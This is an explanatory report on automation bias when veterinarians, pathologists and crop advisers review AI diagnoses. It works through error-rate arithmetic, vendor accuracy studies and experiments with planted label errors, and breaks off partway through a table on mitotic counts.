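# Automation bias in AI-assisted veterinary and crop diagnosis: do professional reviewers catch the model's errors?

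## What human review of an AI diagnosis is for, and how it can fail

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough against other evidence. Psychologists first described it in aircraft cockpits, but it can arise wherever software proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision, which now includes veterinary clinics, diagnostic laboratories, farms and crop advisory services. Heinlein (2026), in *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in veterinary medicine decision-making*, cites a 2024 survey of 3,968 veterinary professionals in which 39.2% used artificial intelligence (AI) in medical practice. The most common concern in the survey was AI's reliability and accuracy, named by 70.3%.

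The usual answer to that concern is to keep a person in charge. The reviewer is whoever sees the AI output and decides what to do about it, such as a veterinarian, pathologist, farmer, agronomist or extension officer (an adviser who brings agricultural research to farmers). The reviewer should correct the model's wrong answers and leave its right ones alone. People who set up a review tend to think only about the wrong answers, and the arithmetic later in this section shows why that is a mistake.

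### A dog and a tomato leaf

A vet in general practice examines a dog that has been vomiting since the night before, X-rays its abdomen and uploads the images to a commercial AI service. A few minutes later, the service returns a report that doesn't mention a blocked intestine. Finck, d'Anjou and colleagues point out in *Radiographic Diagnosis of Mechanical Obstruction in Dogs* that obstruction is a frequent cause of acute vomiting in dogs and needs prompt diagnosis, so missing one could be serious. The service could plausibly have missed one, since Ma, Faulkner and colleagues (2026) tested six such services in *Pilot study* and found that they often missed obstructions of the small intestine.

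A vet's main advantage over an AI model that reads X-rays is access to information outside the image. The vet can press on a dog's belly, ask the owner whether it might have swallowed something, run blood tests, and repeat the X-ray in a few hours or do an ultrasound. But the vet usually lacks a specialist's skill at reading the X-ray itself. Cohen and Gordon (2022) note in *First, do no harm* that the person who receives these reports is not a radiologist and often not a specialist of any kind, yet holds the legal relationship with client and patient and carries the liability that goes with it. Proposals for human medicine assume that a radiologist will do the checking. A vet in general practice may well have ordered the report because they were unsure about reading the X-ray alone, and a second look at the same X-ray is then a weak check.

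To judge an AI's report, people compare it with a reference diagnosis, which they treat as true. Ma and colleagues confirmed the diagnoses in their test cases by surgery, necropsy (examination after death), CT, ultrasound, cytology or, where appropriate, the response to treatment. A vet who operates learns within hours whether the report was right. If the dog goes home and recovers, nobody learns whether a partial blockage passed by itself, and if the dog gets worse, the owner may take it to another clinic. Cohen and Gordon observe that vets must make many decisions at a single visit, often with little or no follow-up, so fewer checks exist to expose a wrong AI diagnosis than in human medicine. They also describe a harder case, in which a model reports nodules in the lungs, the vet reads them as spreading cancer, and the owner chooses euthanasia. Without a necropsy, nobody would find out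 if that diagnosis was wrong.

A tomato grower photographs a spotted leaf, and a phone app diagnoses early blight, a fungal disease, and recommends a fungicide. The grower asks a crop adviser whether to spray. The app had one photograph of one leaf, but the adviser can walk the rows to see whether the spots follow the irrigation line, turn over other leaves, look at the fruit, and ask about last week's rain and spraying. These checks matter because bacterial spot also produces small brown lesions, and a product that acts only on fungi will not stop it.

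A laboratory test could settle the diagnosis, but the result may take days and the grower wants to spray tomorrow. What happens after spraying is poor evidence of whether the diagnosis was right. If the spots stop spreading, the fungicide may have worked or the weather may have turned dry, and the grower can't tell which without having left a strip unsprayed. Most of the feedback that reaches the adviser will therefore make the app look more accurate than it is. Similarly, a vet who has used an X-ray service for a year and "never had a problem with it" has only weak evidence that it is accurate, because most errors would not have come to light.

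### The ways a reviewer goes wrong

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, the reviewer follows AI output that is wrong, as when an adviser endorses a fungicide although the pattern in the field points to bacteria. In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem because the AI did not flag it, as when a vet sends home a dog with an obstruction because the report did not mention one. Cohen and Gordon apply the idea to veterinary radiology, describing automation bias as accepting a machine's decision regardless of the clinical picture or conflicting information. They expect it to be worse where no specialist takes part.

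The vocabulary comes from aviation research. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested pilots in simulated flights where the automation could lead them into both kinds of error. It defined the bias as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively seeking information. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, measured the bias in a simpler setting. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. These students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was not. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Yet they responded correctly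 to more events overall, 88.67 against 83.68. An aid can thus raise total accuracy while its users miss things they would have caught alone, and the total doesn't reveal those misses.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no difference to omission or commission errors, and neither did putting the word "Verify" on every instruction. Telling students that they must check the aid did not reliably help either. Training that explained both kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 under ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors. The participants were students at a simulator, so the exact figures do not transfer to a clinic, but the results still cast doubt on any practice whose only safeguard is an instruction to double-check.

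People can miss an aid's errors even when they know it can fail, partly because their attention is divided. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency, or monitoring a machine less closely, appears when several tasks compete for the operator's attention, as they do for a vet with a full waiting room. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably.

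Reviewers can also under-rely on AI, giving correct advice too little weight. For example, a vet who remembers one absurd report may dismiss the next, even though it correctly identifies an obstruction. A general reluctance to use algorithms is called algorithm aversion. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on reliance, considers over-reliance and under-reliance together because a reviewer needs to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A reviewer who simply becomes more suspicious of all AI advice will accept less incorrect advice but reject more that is correct.

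Anchoring is the pull of a final judgement towards a value seen earlier, here the AI's estimate. It is less visible because it can occur even when the reviewer changes the output. Suppose the adviser thinks 10% of the leaf area is diseased, the app then displays 30%, and the adviser settles on 15%. Researchers measure this shift as the weight of advice, which is the distance moved divided by the distance between the first estimate and the AI's figure: (15 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.25. A value of 0 means the reviewer kept the first estimate, and 1 means the reviewer fully adopted the AI's. If the adviser had seen the app's figure first, there would be no independent estimate from which to measure the shift.

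The same difficulty affects automation bias itself. A vet who accepts a report that misses an obstruction may have been swayed by the report, or may have been unable to see the obstruction anyway. Raees and Papangelis point out that simple counts of accepted errors combine errors caused by the machine's influence with errors the human would have made independently. Skitka could separate the two because half the students worked without the aid. The cause matters for the remedy, since a clinic can address automation bias by changing its workflow but can address a lack of skill only with training or a specialist.

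### How many errors are left after review

Four quantities describe a review, each of them a share between 0 and 100%:

- The model error rate, *e*, is the share of AI outputs that are wrong.
- The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer corrects.
- The false override rate, *f*, is the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer changes to something wrong.
- The override rate is the share of all AI outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, rightly or wrongly.

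A final decision can be wrong in two ways. Either the model was wrong and the reviewer did not correct it, which happens in a share *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases, or the model was right and the reviewer spoiled its answer, which happens in a share (1 − *e*)*f*. Adding them gives

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The reviewer changes *ec* of all outputs for the better and (1 − *e*)*f* for the worse, so the override rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*. This assumes that a reviewer who rightly rejects an output then arrives at the right answer. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) sets out equivalent calculations for yes-or-no decisions.

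Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases and two reviewers each see 1,000 of its outputs, 100 wrong and 900 correct.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate *c* | 60% | 15% |
| False override rate *f* | 5% | 10% |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 60 | 15 |
| Wrong outputs left standing | 40 | 85 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 45 | 90 |
| Override rate | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Final decisions that are wrong | 8.5% | 17.5% |

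Reviewers A and B both overrode 10.5% of the model's outputs, but Reviewer A reduced the error rate from 10% to 8.5%, while Reviewer B raised it to 17.5%. A manager who looked only at the override logs would miss this difference, and might be reassured that the override rate was close to the model's error rate. The clinic would make fewer errors by accepting every output without review than by having Reviewer B check them. Overriding 10.5% of outputs at random would leave 18.4% wrong, which is only slightly worse than Reviewer B's result.

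An override rate on its own therefore does not show whether review works. With this model, a rate of 10.5% is compatible with anything from 0.5% to 20.5% of final decisions being wrong, depending on which outputs the reviewer overrides. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, a reviewer who overrides 30% of the recommendations of a model that is 70% accurate can end up anywhere between 40% and 100% correct. Their analysis does allow one firm inference from the override rate if *e* is known. If the override rate is more than twice the model's error rate, the result must be worse than no review, because even a reviewer who corrected every wrong output would have spoiled a larger number of correct ones. For a model with 10% errors that limit is 20%, and an override rate below it does not show whether review helped or harmed.

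Experimenters have had the same problem. Raees and Papangelis found that eight of their 22 studies reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often people switched to its answer, but neither figure shows whether the agreement or the switch was right. Based on three experiments, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also recommends examining responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately, as splitting *c* from *f* does.

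Review pays for itself when the corrections outnumber the spoiled answers, that is, when *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*. The break-even false override rate is therefore

*f* = *ec* / (1 − *e*)

This limit is 6.7% for Reviewer A, whose actual rate of 5% is slightly below it, and 1.7% for Reviewer B, whose actual rate of 10% is well above it. When nine outputs in ten are correct, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one to do more good than harm. Reviewer A is twelve times as likely, and Reviewer B is one and a half times as likely.

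As models improve, reviewers need a lower false override rate to do more good than harm. If Reviewer A checks a model that is wrong in only 2% of cases, with *c* and *f* unchanged, the break-even false override rate falls to 1.2%, and the reviewer who used to help now raises the error rate from 2% to 5.7%. In practice, the reviewer's habits would probably change too. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people came to over-rely on a highly accurate system and under-relied on a poor one. Both *c* and *f* might therefore fall with the new version, so last year's figures should be checked before they are reused.

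The formula assumes that a reviewer who rejects a wrong answer will then find the right one, which is doubtful in diagnosis. It holds for a yes-or-no question, but a vomiting dog could have many diseases, and a vet who correctly doubts "gastritis" may settle on pancreatitis when the dog has swallowed a corn cob. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who rejected a wrong AI suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time. Those were hard items on which the model had low confidence, so a vet who can examine the animal might do much better. But if Reviewer A in the example rejects 60% of the wrong outputs and finds the right answer in 28.9% of those cases, the true catch rate is about 17%, and 12.8% of final decisions are wrong. The review that appeared useful is then harmful. The catch rate therefore has to count only the rejections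 that lead to a right answer.

The formula also gives every error the same weight. Cohen and Gordon list harms ranging from a useless report that adds to the client's bill, to delayed care after a missed finding, to surgery or euthanasia after a false one. A clinic might accept several needless ultrasound scans for each obstruction it catches, and a grower might consider an unnecessary spray an inexpensive precaution. When harms differ this much, it makes sense to calculate *e*, *c* and *f* separately for each important finding and to weight the errors by the harm they cause.

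All of this depends on *c* and *f*, which an ordinary record system does not hold. Software can log each override, but to learn *c* and *f* someone has to either obtain reference diagnoses for a sample of cases, including those in which the reviewer agreed with the AI, or plant wrong outputs among the real ones and count how many the reviewer corrects. Heinlein calls for research on how far a wrong recommendation sways a vet's decision. A clinic cannot answer that question for its own staff from its override log alone.

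## Finding out where the model errs before relying on review

Whether review helps depends first on the model's error rate, *e*. A buyer can measure *e* before review begins, and usually has to, because nobody else has measured it for that product on those patients. A single overall figure is not enough, because the same X-ray service may be reliable on enlarged hearts and poor on blocked intestines. A vet who knows this can focus on checking the intestines.

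### Approval, disclosure and versions

In the US, a company can sell a diagnostic AI for animals without showing any authority how accurate it is. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *How FDA Regulates Animal Devices* that it does not require pre-market approval for devices intended for animals. Companies that make only animal devices do not have to register with the agency or follow its post-market reporting rules. The FDA can act against a misbranded or adulterated device, but that does not test how well the device reads X-rays.

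EU law has much the same effect. The AI Act puts heavier duties on high-risk systems, which include diagnostic software that EU medical-device law requires an outside body to assess. *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a note by the law firm Taylor Wessing, reports that a political agreement of 7 May 2026 settled this point. But EU medical-device law covers products for human patients, and First AI Movers, a consultancy, puts veterinary decision support in the standard-risk group. It adds that some veterinary products carry a CE mark, the EU's mark of conformity, although the law does not require one. The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 likewise define a medical device by its use on human beings. The British Veterinary Association's *Policy Position on Artificial Intelligence in the Veterinary Profession* gives the profession general principles for safe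 use, but it does not set a test that products must pass.

Vendors could fill the gap by publishing their own figures, but most do not. Brundage (2026), in *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure*, archived the websites of 71 clinical AI products on the North American market in November 2025 and checked each against a list of 25 items, such as sensitivity, the origin of the training data and known failures. The public pages for 45 products disclosed none of the items. About 37% of imaging products came with accuracy figures or peer-reviewed evidence, compared with 2% of text-generating products, which include tools that suggest diagnoses. Only one vendor gave the breed, age and sex of the animals in its data. Brundage did nearly all the scoring alone. The audit also covered only public pages, so some vendors may have better evidence that they share on request. A buyer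 should ask for it and check which findings it covers. Brundage warns that a vendor may cite a sound study of one finding, such as fluid around the lungs, while selling a platform that reports dozens.

Even a good published figure may describe a product that has since changed. Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues (2025) tested SignalRAY, a service that more than 2,300 clinics use, in July 2022. They report in *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* that it is updated continuously and has no version numbers, so nobody outside the company can say how closely today's service resembles the one they tested. It may well be better, but the radiologist Ryan Appleby, interviewed in the American Animal Hospital Association's magazine article *AI radiology tools in vet med*, warns of "model drift", in which a system's performance slips over time. A buyer can at least ask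 when the service last changed and request notice of the next change.

### Two studies of X-ray services

The most useful independent test so far is by Ma and colleagues, who submitted abdominal X-rays of 53 dogs from general practices to six commercial services between September and December 2024. The services rejected a few, which left 307 evaluations. Sensitivity, the share of real cases detected, ranged across the services from 23% to 69% for obstruction of the small intestine and from 28% to 78% for all findings together. When a service reported a finding, that finding was present 25% to 54% of the time. Ma and colleagues concluded that none of the services appeared suitable for clinical use in its current form.

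One case shows how plain a missed obstruction can be. Asteris, in *Vet AI Radiology Accuracy* (2026), describes a dog with a river stone stuck in its small intestine, clearly visible in both views. Two of the six services called the dog normal, and a third called it abnormal without identifying the obstruction. (Asteris sells software for sending X-rays to human radiologists, so it has an interest in such stories.)

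Only two of the study's 53 dogs were normal, so it is informative about missed disease but provides very little evidence about false alarms in healthy dogs. The services separated abnormal dogs from normal ones with 70% to 90% accuracy, but a service that called every dog abnormal would have scored 96%. Ma and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on abnormal dogs and the accuracy on normal dogs, which was 60% to 65%. Half of that figure depends on the two normal dogs, and a different answer on one of them would change a service's score by 25 points. The obstruction figures are also rough. Even if 26 of the dogs had been obstructed, a measured sensitivity of 69% would fit a true value anywhere from about 50% to 83%.

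Ndiaye and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion. They gave 50 X-ray studies of dogs and cats to the AI SignalRAY and to 11 board-certified veterinary radiologists, each of whom read about half of them, and scored how often each reader correctly classified findings as normal or abnormal. The AI was right on 90.2% of findings, compared with 91.0% for the best radiologist and 87.5% for the median radiologist. It recognised 94.4% of normal findings, more than any of the radiologists, but detected only 68.8% of abnormal ones, compared with 82.4% for the median radiologist.

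Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) raised several objections to the study by Ndiaye and colleagues in a commentary with the same title. The most serious concerns the reference diagnosis, which was not confirmed by surgery, necropsy or follow-up. Ndiaye and colleagues counted a finding as abnormal if at least half of the readers called it abnormal, and they included the AI as a reader. Suppose two of five radiologists call a finding abnormal and three call it normal. If the AI calls it abnormal, three of the six readers agree and the finding counts as abnormal; otherwise it counts as normal. The AI is scored as correct either way. Because each radiologist also had a vote, this method inflates every reader's score and does not by itself explain why the AI ranked so high.

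The mix of findings also explains some of the difference between the two studies. By the readers' consensus, 84% of the findings in the favourable study were normal, so a reader who called everything normal would have been 84% accurate. A model that leans towards "normal" does well on such a sample and badly on a sample of sick dogs, which is roughly what the two studies found. Joslyn and colleagues also object that the statistical test treated thousands of findings from 50 patients as if they were independent, and that the X-rays came from a teaching hospital, where technique is probably better than in general practice. Three of these four critics also co-wrote the study by Ma and colleagues, so the two unfavourable sources are not independent of each other. Their objections still hold, since anyone can check them against the original paper. *Monitoring and reducing errors in veterinary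 radiology* (Kneissl, 2026), an editorial in the same journal, repeated the favourable result nine months later without mentioning the critique.

For a clinic, the most important result from Ndiaye and colleagues is that the AI detected only 68.8% of the abnormal findings, even though its own vote helped decide which answers counted as correct. Some of the findings it missed were probably trivial, because the study included abnormalities that the radiologists considered insignificant. Still, a vet who is reassured by "no abnormality found" is relying on the service where it is least accurate.

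### One hundred obstructed dogs

In this hypothetical example, X-rays of 100 dogs that have an obstruction go to a service at either end of the range that Ma and colleagues found, and a vet reviews every report. The catch rates, 50% for a middling reviewer and 80% for a good one, are assumptions.

| | Sensitivity 23% | Sensitivity 69% |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructions the AI misses | 77 | 31 |
| Still missed after review, catch rate 50% | 38.5 | 15.5 |
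| Still missed after review, catch rate 80% | 15.4 | 6.2 |

The weakest service with a reviewer who catches 80% of its errors leaves about as many dogs undiagnosed as the strongest service with a reviewer who catches 50%. Choosing the better service therefore helps about as much here as raising the reviewer's catch rate from 50% to 80%, and is probably easier. A clinic that accepts no more than five missed obstructions in 100 needs a catch rate of about 94% with the weakest service and 84% with the strongest.

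These calculations assume that the vet never dismisses an obstruction the AI correctly reported. They also need a separate catch rate for missed findings, which is probably lower than the rate for false ones. A false report gives the vet a specific obstruction to check for, but nothing in a report prompts the vet to look for one it left out. Brundage makes the same point about AI tools that write up consultations, where a reviewer has to reconstruct the visit from memory to notice an omission.

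### What a positive result means

False alarms depend heavily on prevalence, the share of examined animals that have the condition. As of 6 November 2026, Vetology's *Full Metrics by Condition* provides real figures for calculating this effect, listing the sensitivity and specificity of all 92 findings the vendor's service reports. Specificity is the share of animals without the condition that the test leaves unflagged. One finding is segmental distension of a dog's small intestine, where one stretch of bowel is swollen and the rest is not, a classic sign of obstruction. Its sensitivity is 70.9% and its specificity is 93.4%.

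If *s* is the sensitivity, *q* the specificity and *p* the prevalence, the share of positive results that are right, called the positive predictive value, is

positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*))

In Vetology's test cases the prevalence was 2%. Suppose that among dogs X-rayed because a vet already suspects an obstruction it is 25%. For 1,000 dogs in each group:

| | Prevalence 2% | Prevalence 25% |
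|---|---|---|
| Dogs with the sign | 20 | 250 |
| Correctly flagged | 14 | 177 |
| Missed | 6 | 73 |
| Falsely flagged | 65 | 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | 18% | 78% |
| Share of unflagged dogs that have the sign | 0.6% | 9.4% |

Both columns describe the same software, but a vet could sensibly override most of its flags in the first group, while doing so in the second would be dangerous. The last row shows that the absence of a flag is more reliable in the first group. An unflagged dog there is almost certainly free of the sign, while about one in eleven unflagged dogs in the second group has it, and their vets were already worried about them. A clinic that uses the service for both routine screening and emergencies should calculate these figures separately for each use.

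False alarms also add up across findings. Vetology lists 19 abdominal findings for dogs, with specificities from 78.5% to 99.6%. The 19 false-alarm rates sum to 1.3, so a dog with none of these conditions would get 1.3 false findings on average. A vet who regularly sees this many may learn to skim the list.

Vetology's figures come with qualifications that a buyer should look for in any such table. Vetology used radiologists' labels as the reference, so its 70.9% is not comparable with the 23% to 69% that Ma and colleagues measured against confirmed diagnoses. The service does not assess conditions missing from its list, so the lack of a finding for one of them is not evidence that the animal is free of it. All the figures come from skeletally mature animals, which excludes puppies, although they are especially prone to swallowing objects. Vetology also dates each version, and the figures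 for segmental distension are for one released in October 2026.

### Crop photographs, diagnoses and doses

Disease-recognition apps have long been more accurate in published tests than in fields. In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection* (2016), Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé trained a model on PlantVillage, a collection of photographs of single, evenly lit leaves against plain backgrounds. The model was right on 99% of unseen photographs from the same collection, but on only about 31% of photographs from other sources. Growers' phone photographs differ from the training set because they can include shadows, soil, overlapping leaves and two diseases at once. Models have improved greatly since 2016, but a buyer can still rely on an accuracy figure only for photographs like those in the test.

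Many newer products use vision-language models, general-purpose systems that take a picture and a question and answer in text. *AgroBench* (Shinoda, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them on multiple-choice questions that agronomists had written or checked. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best at naming the disease in a photograph, scoring 64%, compared with about 22% for guessing. GPT-4o is now several generations old and its successors may do much better, so a buyer should ask for the score of the model inside the product. The test was easier than diagnosis in the field in some respects, because the annotators removed unclear photographs and the models chose from five possible answers, one of them correct. According to *CPJ* (2025), a paper on pest diagnosis, more than half of the errors on AgroBench came from missing agricultural knowledge, so sharper photographs would not have prevented them.

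Test sets can also distort the mix of diseases. The test in *AgriChain* (2026) has 1,000 photographs, roughly 30 for each of 33 diseases, which is a fair way to compare models. But a tomato grower may see two diseases all season, and the average over 33 is a poor guide to the model's accuracy on those two.

AgroBench also shows why a buyer should count wrong diagnoses and wrong treatments separately. GPT-4o scored 87% on choosing how to manage a disease but only 64% on naming one. This is partly because many diseases call for the same measures, so a model can name the wrong fungus and still recommend the right spray. Many of the management questions could also be answered without the photographs. One smaller model, LLaVA-Next-8B, scored 73% on them with the photographs and 70% without. Advice that sounds competent may therefore hardly depend on what the photograph shows.

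Models also sometimes recommend the wrong treatment after a correct diagnosis. In AgroBench, the correct advice for a bacterial leaf spot on alfalfa depends on whether the infection is at an early or a severe stage, so identifying the disease is not enough to choose the treatment. The dose can also be wrong. If software records a 22-pound (10 kg) dog as weighing 22 kg, it will recommend 2.2 times the proper dose even when its diagnosis is correct. A reviewer who has just confirmed the diagnosis may not think to check the dose calculation. The buyer needs one error rate for diagnosis and another for treatment and dose, because a good score on the first is no evidence about the second.

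### Errors that the model and the reviewer share

Review works best when the reviewer and the model fail on different cases. If both read the same X-ray, they will tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose that 70 of the 100 obstructed dogs have good X-rays and 30 have poor ones, and that the model and the vet, each reading alone, miss 20% of obstructions on good X-rays and 60% on poor ones. Each misses 32 dogs overall, 14 with good X-rays and 18 with poor ones. When the vet reviews the model's 32 misses, 14 × 0.2 + 18 × 0.6 = 13.6 of them remain, a catch rate of 57.5%. This is lower than the 68% you would get from the vet's overall miss rate, which would leave about 10, because more than half of the model's misses are on poor X-rays, where the vet does badly too. The calculation assumes that the two fail independently within each group. If a loop of bowel hides the same stone from both of them,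 the catch rate is lower again.

Poor images are common. In *Abstracts of the European Veterinary Diagnostic Imaging (EVDI) Congress* (2026), Ma and colleagues report that 37 of their 53 studies had faults such as a rotated patient or bad exposure. The services' error rate was 19% on those studies and 17% on the rest, a difference too small to mean much with so few dogs. Ndiaye and colleagues found that both the AI and the radiologists were less accurate on findings where the readers disagreed. This is weaker evidence than it seems that people and software err on the same images, partly because the scoring had counted answers as correct for everyone when all the readers agreed, so leaving those findings out lowers everyone's accuracy. The case for shared errors rests more on the fact that neither people nor software can see what the image does not contain.

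Kneissl describes a model that looks for narrowed spaces between a dog's vertebrae. It missed a type of disc injury in which the disc's core shoots out without necessarily narrowing the space. A vet who checks the model by looking at the same X-ray has no better chance of finding the injury. A neurological examination and an MRI scan can find it because they provide information the model didn't have. An adviser who checks a crop app's answer by looking at the grower's photograph has the same problem as the vet. AgroBench put a sample of its questions to 28 students, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and they named the right disease 25% of the time, barely better than guessing. An adviser who knows the local crops would probably do better.

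Shared errors are also the hardest to measure. If radiologists supply the reference diagnoses and tend to overlook a certain kind of obstruction, a model that also misses it is scored as correctly reporting "normal". Neither the vendor's table nor the reviewer will reveal the error, so finding it requires a reference diagnosis based on something other than the image.

### Testing the model on local cases

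A clinic can run such a test itself before it relies on the service. It collects old X-rays of dogs whose diagnosis was later confirmed by other means, submits them, and counts the errors for each important finding. The vendor must not have trained on these cases because, as Appleby points out in AAHA's article, overlap between training and test images inflates accuracy. With 30 confirmed obstructions, the measured sensitivity can be off by about 18 percentage points in either direction, and with 100, by about 10. Thirty cases are enough to tell a service that finds a quarter of obstructions from one that finds two-thirds, but not to choose between two good services, so a small practice may have to pool its cases with other practices.

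The collection needs healthy dogs too, or it will repeat the weakness of the 53-dog study. It will also over-represent obvious cases, because surgery confirms an obstruction only in dogs suspected of having one, and this will make the model look more accurate than it is. Adding every dog that had an ultrasound for vomiting, whatever the result, partly corrects this bias. For crops, an advisory service can photograph plants with the phones that growers actually use, send a sample of each plant to a laboratory, and compare the app's answers with the results before the season when growers have to spray on its advice.

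## What veterinary specialists do with wrong AI output

A laboratory that knows its model's error rate still needs the catch rate and the false override rate, which both depend on its reviewers. In animal medicine, the best direct evidence comes from pathologists, because researchers can show the same cells to many experts, with and without AI, and check each answer against a reference. Christof Bertram and Marc Aubreville worked on all three experiments described here, so the results are not fully independent.

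### Planted errors on horse and dog cells

In *Are fast labeling methods reliable?*, Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues (2020) directly measured how often experts caught wrong labels. Ten pathology experts labelled cells in three sets of 20 images, first unaided and then, after a two-week break, by correcting existing labels. They knew the labels were computer-generated but did not know that the researchers had planted errors among the reference answers.

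The easiest task was to sort cells from the lungs of horses with suspected asthma into five types that look clearly different. In the second task, the experts graded cells from horses that had bled into their lungs during exercise. The grade depends on how much iron pigment a cell holds, which varies continuously, so the border between two grades is a matter of judgement. The third task was to find dividing cells in mast cell tumours, a skin cancer of dogs. Pathologists count these cells to judge how aggressive a tumour is, but the cells are rare and many other things look like them.

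The researchers planted different errors in each task. In the horse images they changed cell types, raised grades by one, deleted labels and added stray or duplicate ones. In the tumour images they deleted the labels of 149 real dividing cells, a fifth of the total, and labelled 149 look-alikes as dividing. They sorted both groups of cells by difficulty, using a classifier's score for each cell.

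| Planted error | Right despite the wrong label | Right on the same cells unaided | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse asthma: wrong cell type | 78% | 86% | −8 |
| Horse asthma: label deleted | 78% | 84% | −6 |
| Horse asthma: stray or duplicate label | 67% | 75% | −8 |
| Lung bleeding: grade one too high | 57% | 59% | −2 |
| Lung bleeding: label deleted | 10% | 28% | −18 |
| Lung bleeding: stray or duplicate label | 54% | 60% | −6 |
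| Dog tumour: dividing cell unlabelled, hard to spot | 18% | 26% | −8 |
| Dog tumour: dividing cell unlabelled, medium | 26% | 43% | −17 |
| Dog tumour: dividing cell unlabelled, easy to spot | 41% | 66% | −25 |
| Dog tumour: fake dividing cell, easy to reject | 29% | 86% | −57 |
| Dog tumour: fake dividing cell, medium | 23% | 83% | −60 |
| Dog tumour: fake dividing cell, hard to reject | 16% | 74% | −58 |

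The experts did worse on every kind of planted error than they had done alone on the same cells. The difference was small in the asthma task. In the tumour task, they left 71% to 84% of the fake dividing cells in place, although they had marked only 14% to 26% of those cells alone. They missed most of even the crudest fakes, which were cells the classifier had scored at 0.2 or less out of 1. Averaged over the difficulty levels, they caught about 23% of the fakes and 28% of the deleted labels. An average expert therefore missed roughly 222 of the 298 planted errors in the tumour images.

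Yet the same experts were more accurate overall with the labels than without them. Their agreement with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.43 to 0.70 on the tumours and from 0.73 to 0.84 on the asthma cells. They were also faster, taking 111 seconds per tumour image instead of 338, and 15 seconds per asthma image instead of 106. Four out of five labels on the tumour images were right, which is better than the experts managed alone, so accepting nearly all of them improved overall accuracy even though it let wrong labels through. Skitka's students also did better overall while missing failures.

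The gain in agreement did not improve the grading decision that the count is meant to support. Marzahl and colleagues also checked the counts against a grading threshold of seven dividing cells per microscope field. Working alone, the experts overestimated in six cases and underestimated in 15, for a total of 21 errors. With the labels, they overestimated in nine and underestimated in 13, for a total of 22. The design also limited the effect of wrong labels on the count, because the researchers had added exactly as many fakes as they had deleted real cells, and the two kinds of error partly cancel. A real model that mostly overcounts would push every reviewer's count up.

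### Why the unaided baseline matters

In the lung-bleeding task run by Marzahl and colleagues, experts left 43% of the raised grades uncorrected, but they also got 41% of the same cells wrong when they worked alone. The wrong label therefore added only two percentage points, and the rest was due to the difficulty of grading. If Marzahl and colleagues had tested only the aided condition, they might well have attributed the 43% to automation bias. A clearer grading scheme might help these experts a lot, while warning them about over-trust would achieve almost nothing.

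The conclusion is the opposite for the fake dividing cells. The experts accepted about 77% of them when shown the AI labels and marked about 19% without the labels, so most of these errors would not have happened without the AI output.

The baseline for the fake labels is not quite fair, because an expert who overlooks a look-alike is scored as correct when working alone but as wrong when the cell is already labelled. Some of the 58-point gap therefore reflects the effort of removing a label rather than a changed opinion about the cell. The deleted labels allow a cleaner comparison, because an expert who overlooks one of those cells is wrong in both conditions. Experts missed about 55% of these cells when working alone and 72% when the surrounding cells had labels. The increase in misses was largest for the cells that were easiest to spot, which suggests that the experts were searching less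 rather than having trouble recognising a dividing cell.

Every expert did the unaided round first, so practice may have helped them in the second round. If it did, the wrong labels harmed their performance more than the table shows.

The labels also made the experts' scores more alike. In the asthma task, their scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 without labels and from 0.82 to 0.86 with them. Marzahl and colleagues welcome this as better repeatability, which is useful to a laboratory that wants consistent results. But experts who have all seen the same wrong label may agree because of it, so a second opinion from a colleague who has also seen the AI output is weaker confirmation than it appears.

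### Twenty-three pathologists and the prognostic cutoff

*Computer-assisted mitotic count using a deep learning–based algorithm improves interobserver reproducibility* (Bertram, Aubreville and colleagues, 2021) tested a working algorithm on the same kind of tumour, with no planted errors. All 23 participants were veterinary pathologists, and 22 were board-certified. Each counted the dividing cells in 50 tumours three times, at least three days apart. In the first round, they chose the area to count themselves. In the second, the algorithm chose the area where it had found the most dividing cells. In the third, it also marked each candidate cell and displayed a confidence value.

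A count of five or more indicates a worse prognosis. For 40 of the tumours, the researchers obtained a reference count by re-staining the same tissue with an antibody that marks dividing cells. This makes the reference much stronger than a vote among pathologists. The table gives the share of readings on the correct side of the cutoff.

| Reference count | Tumours | Unaided | AI picks the area | AI also marks cells | Algorithm alone |
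|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 4 | 75.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50% |
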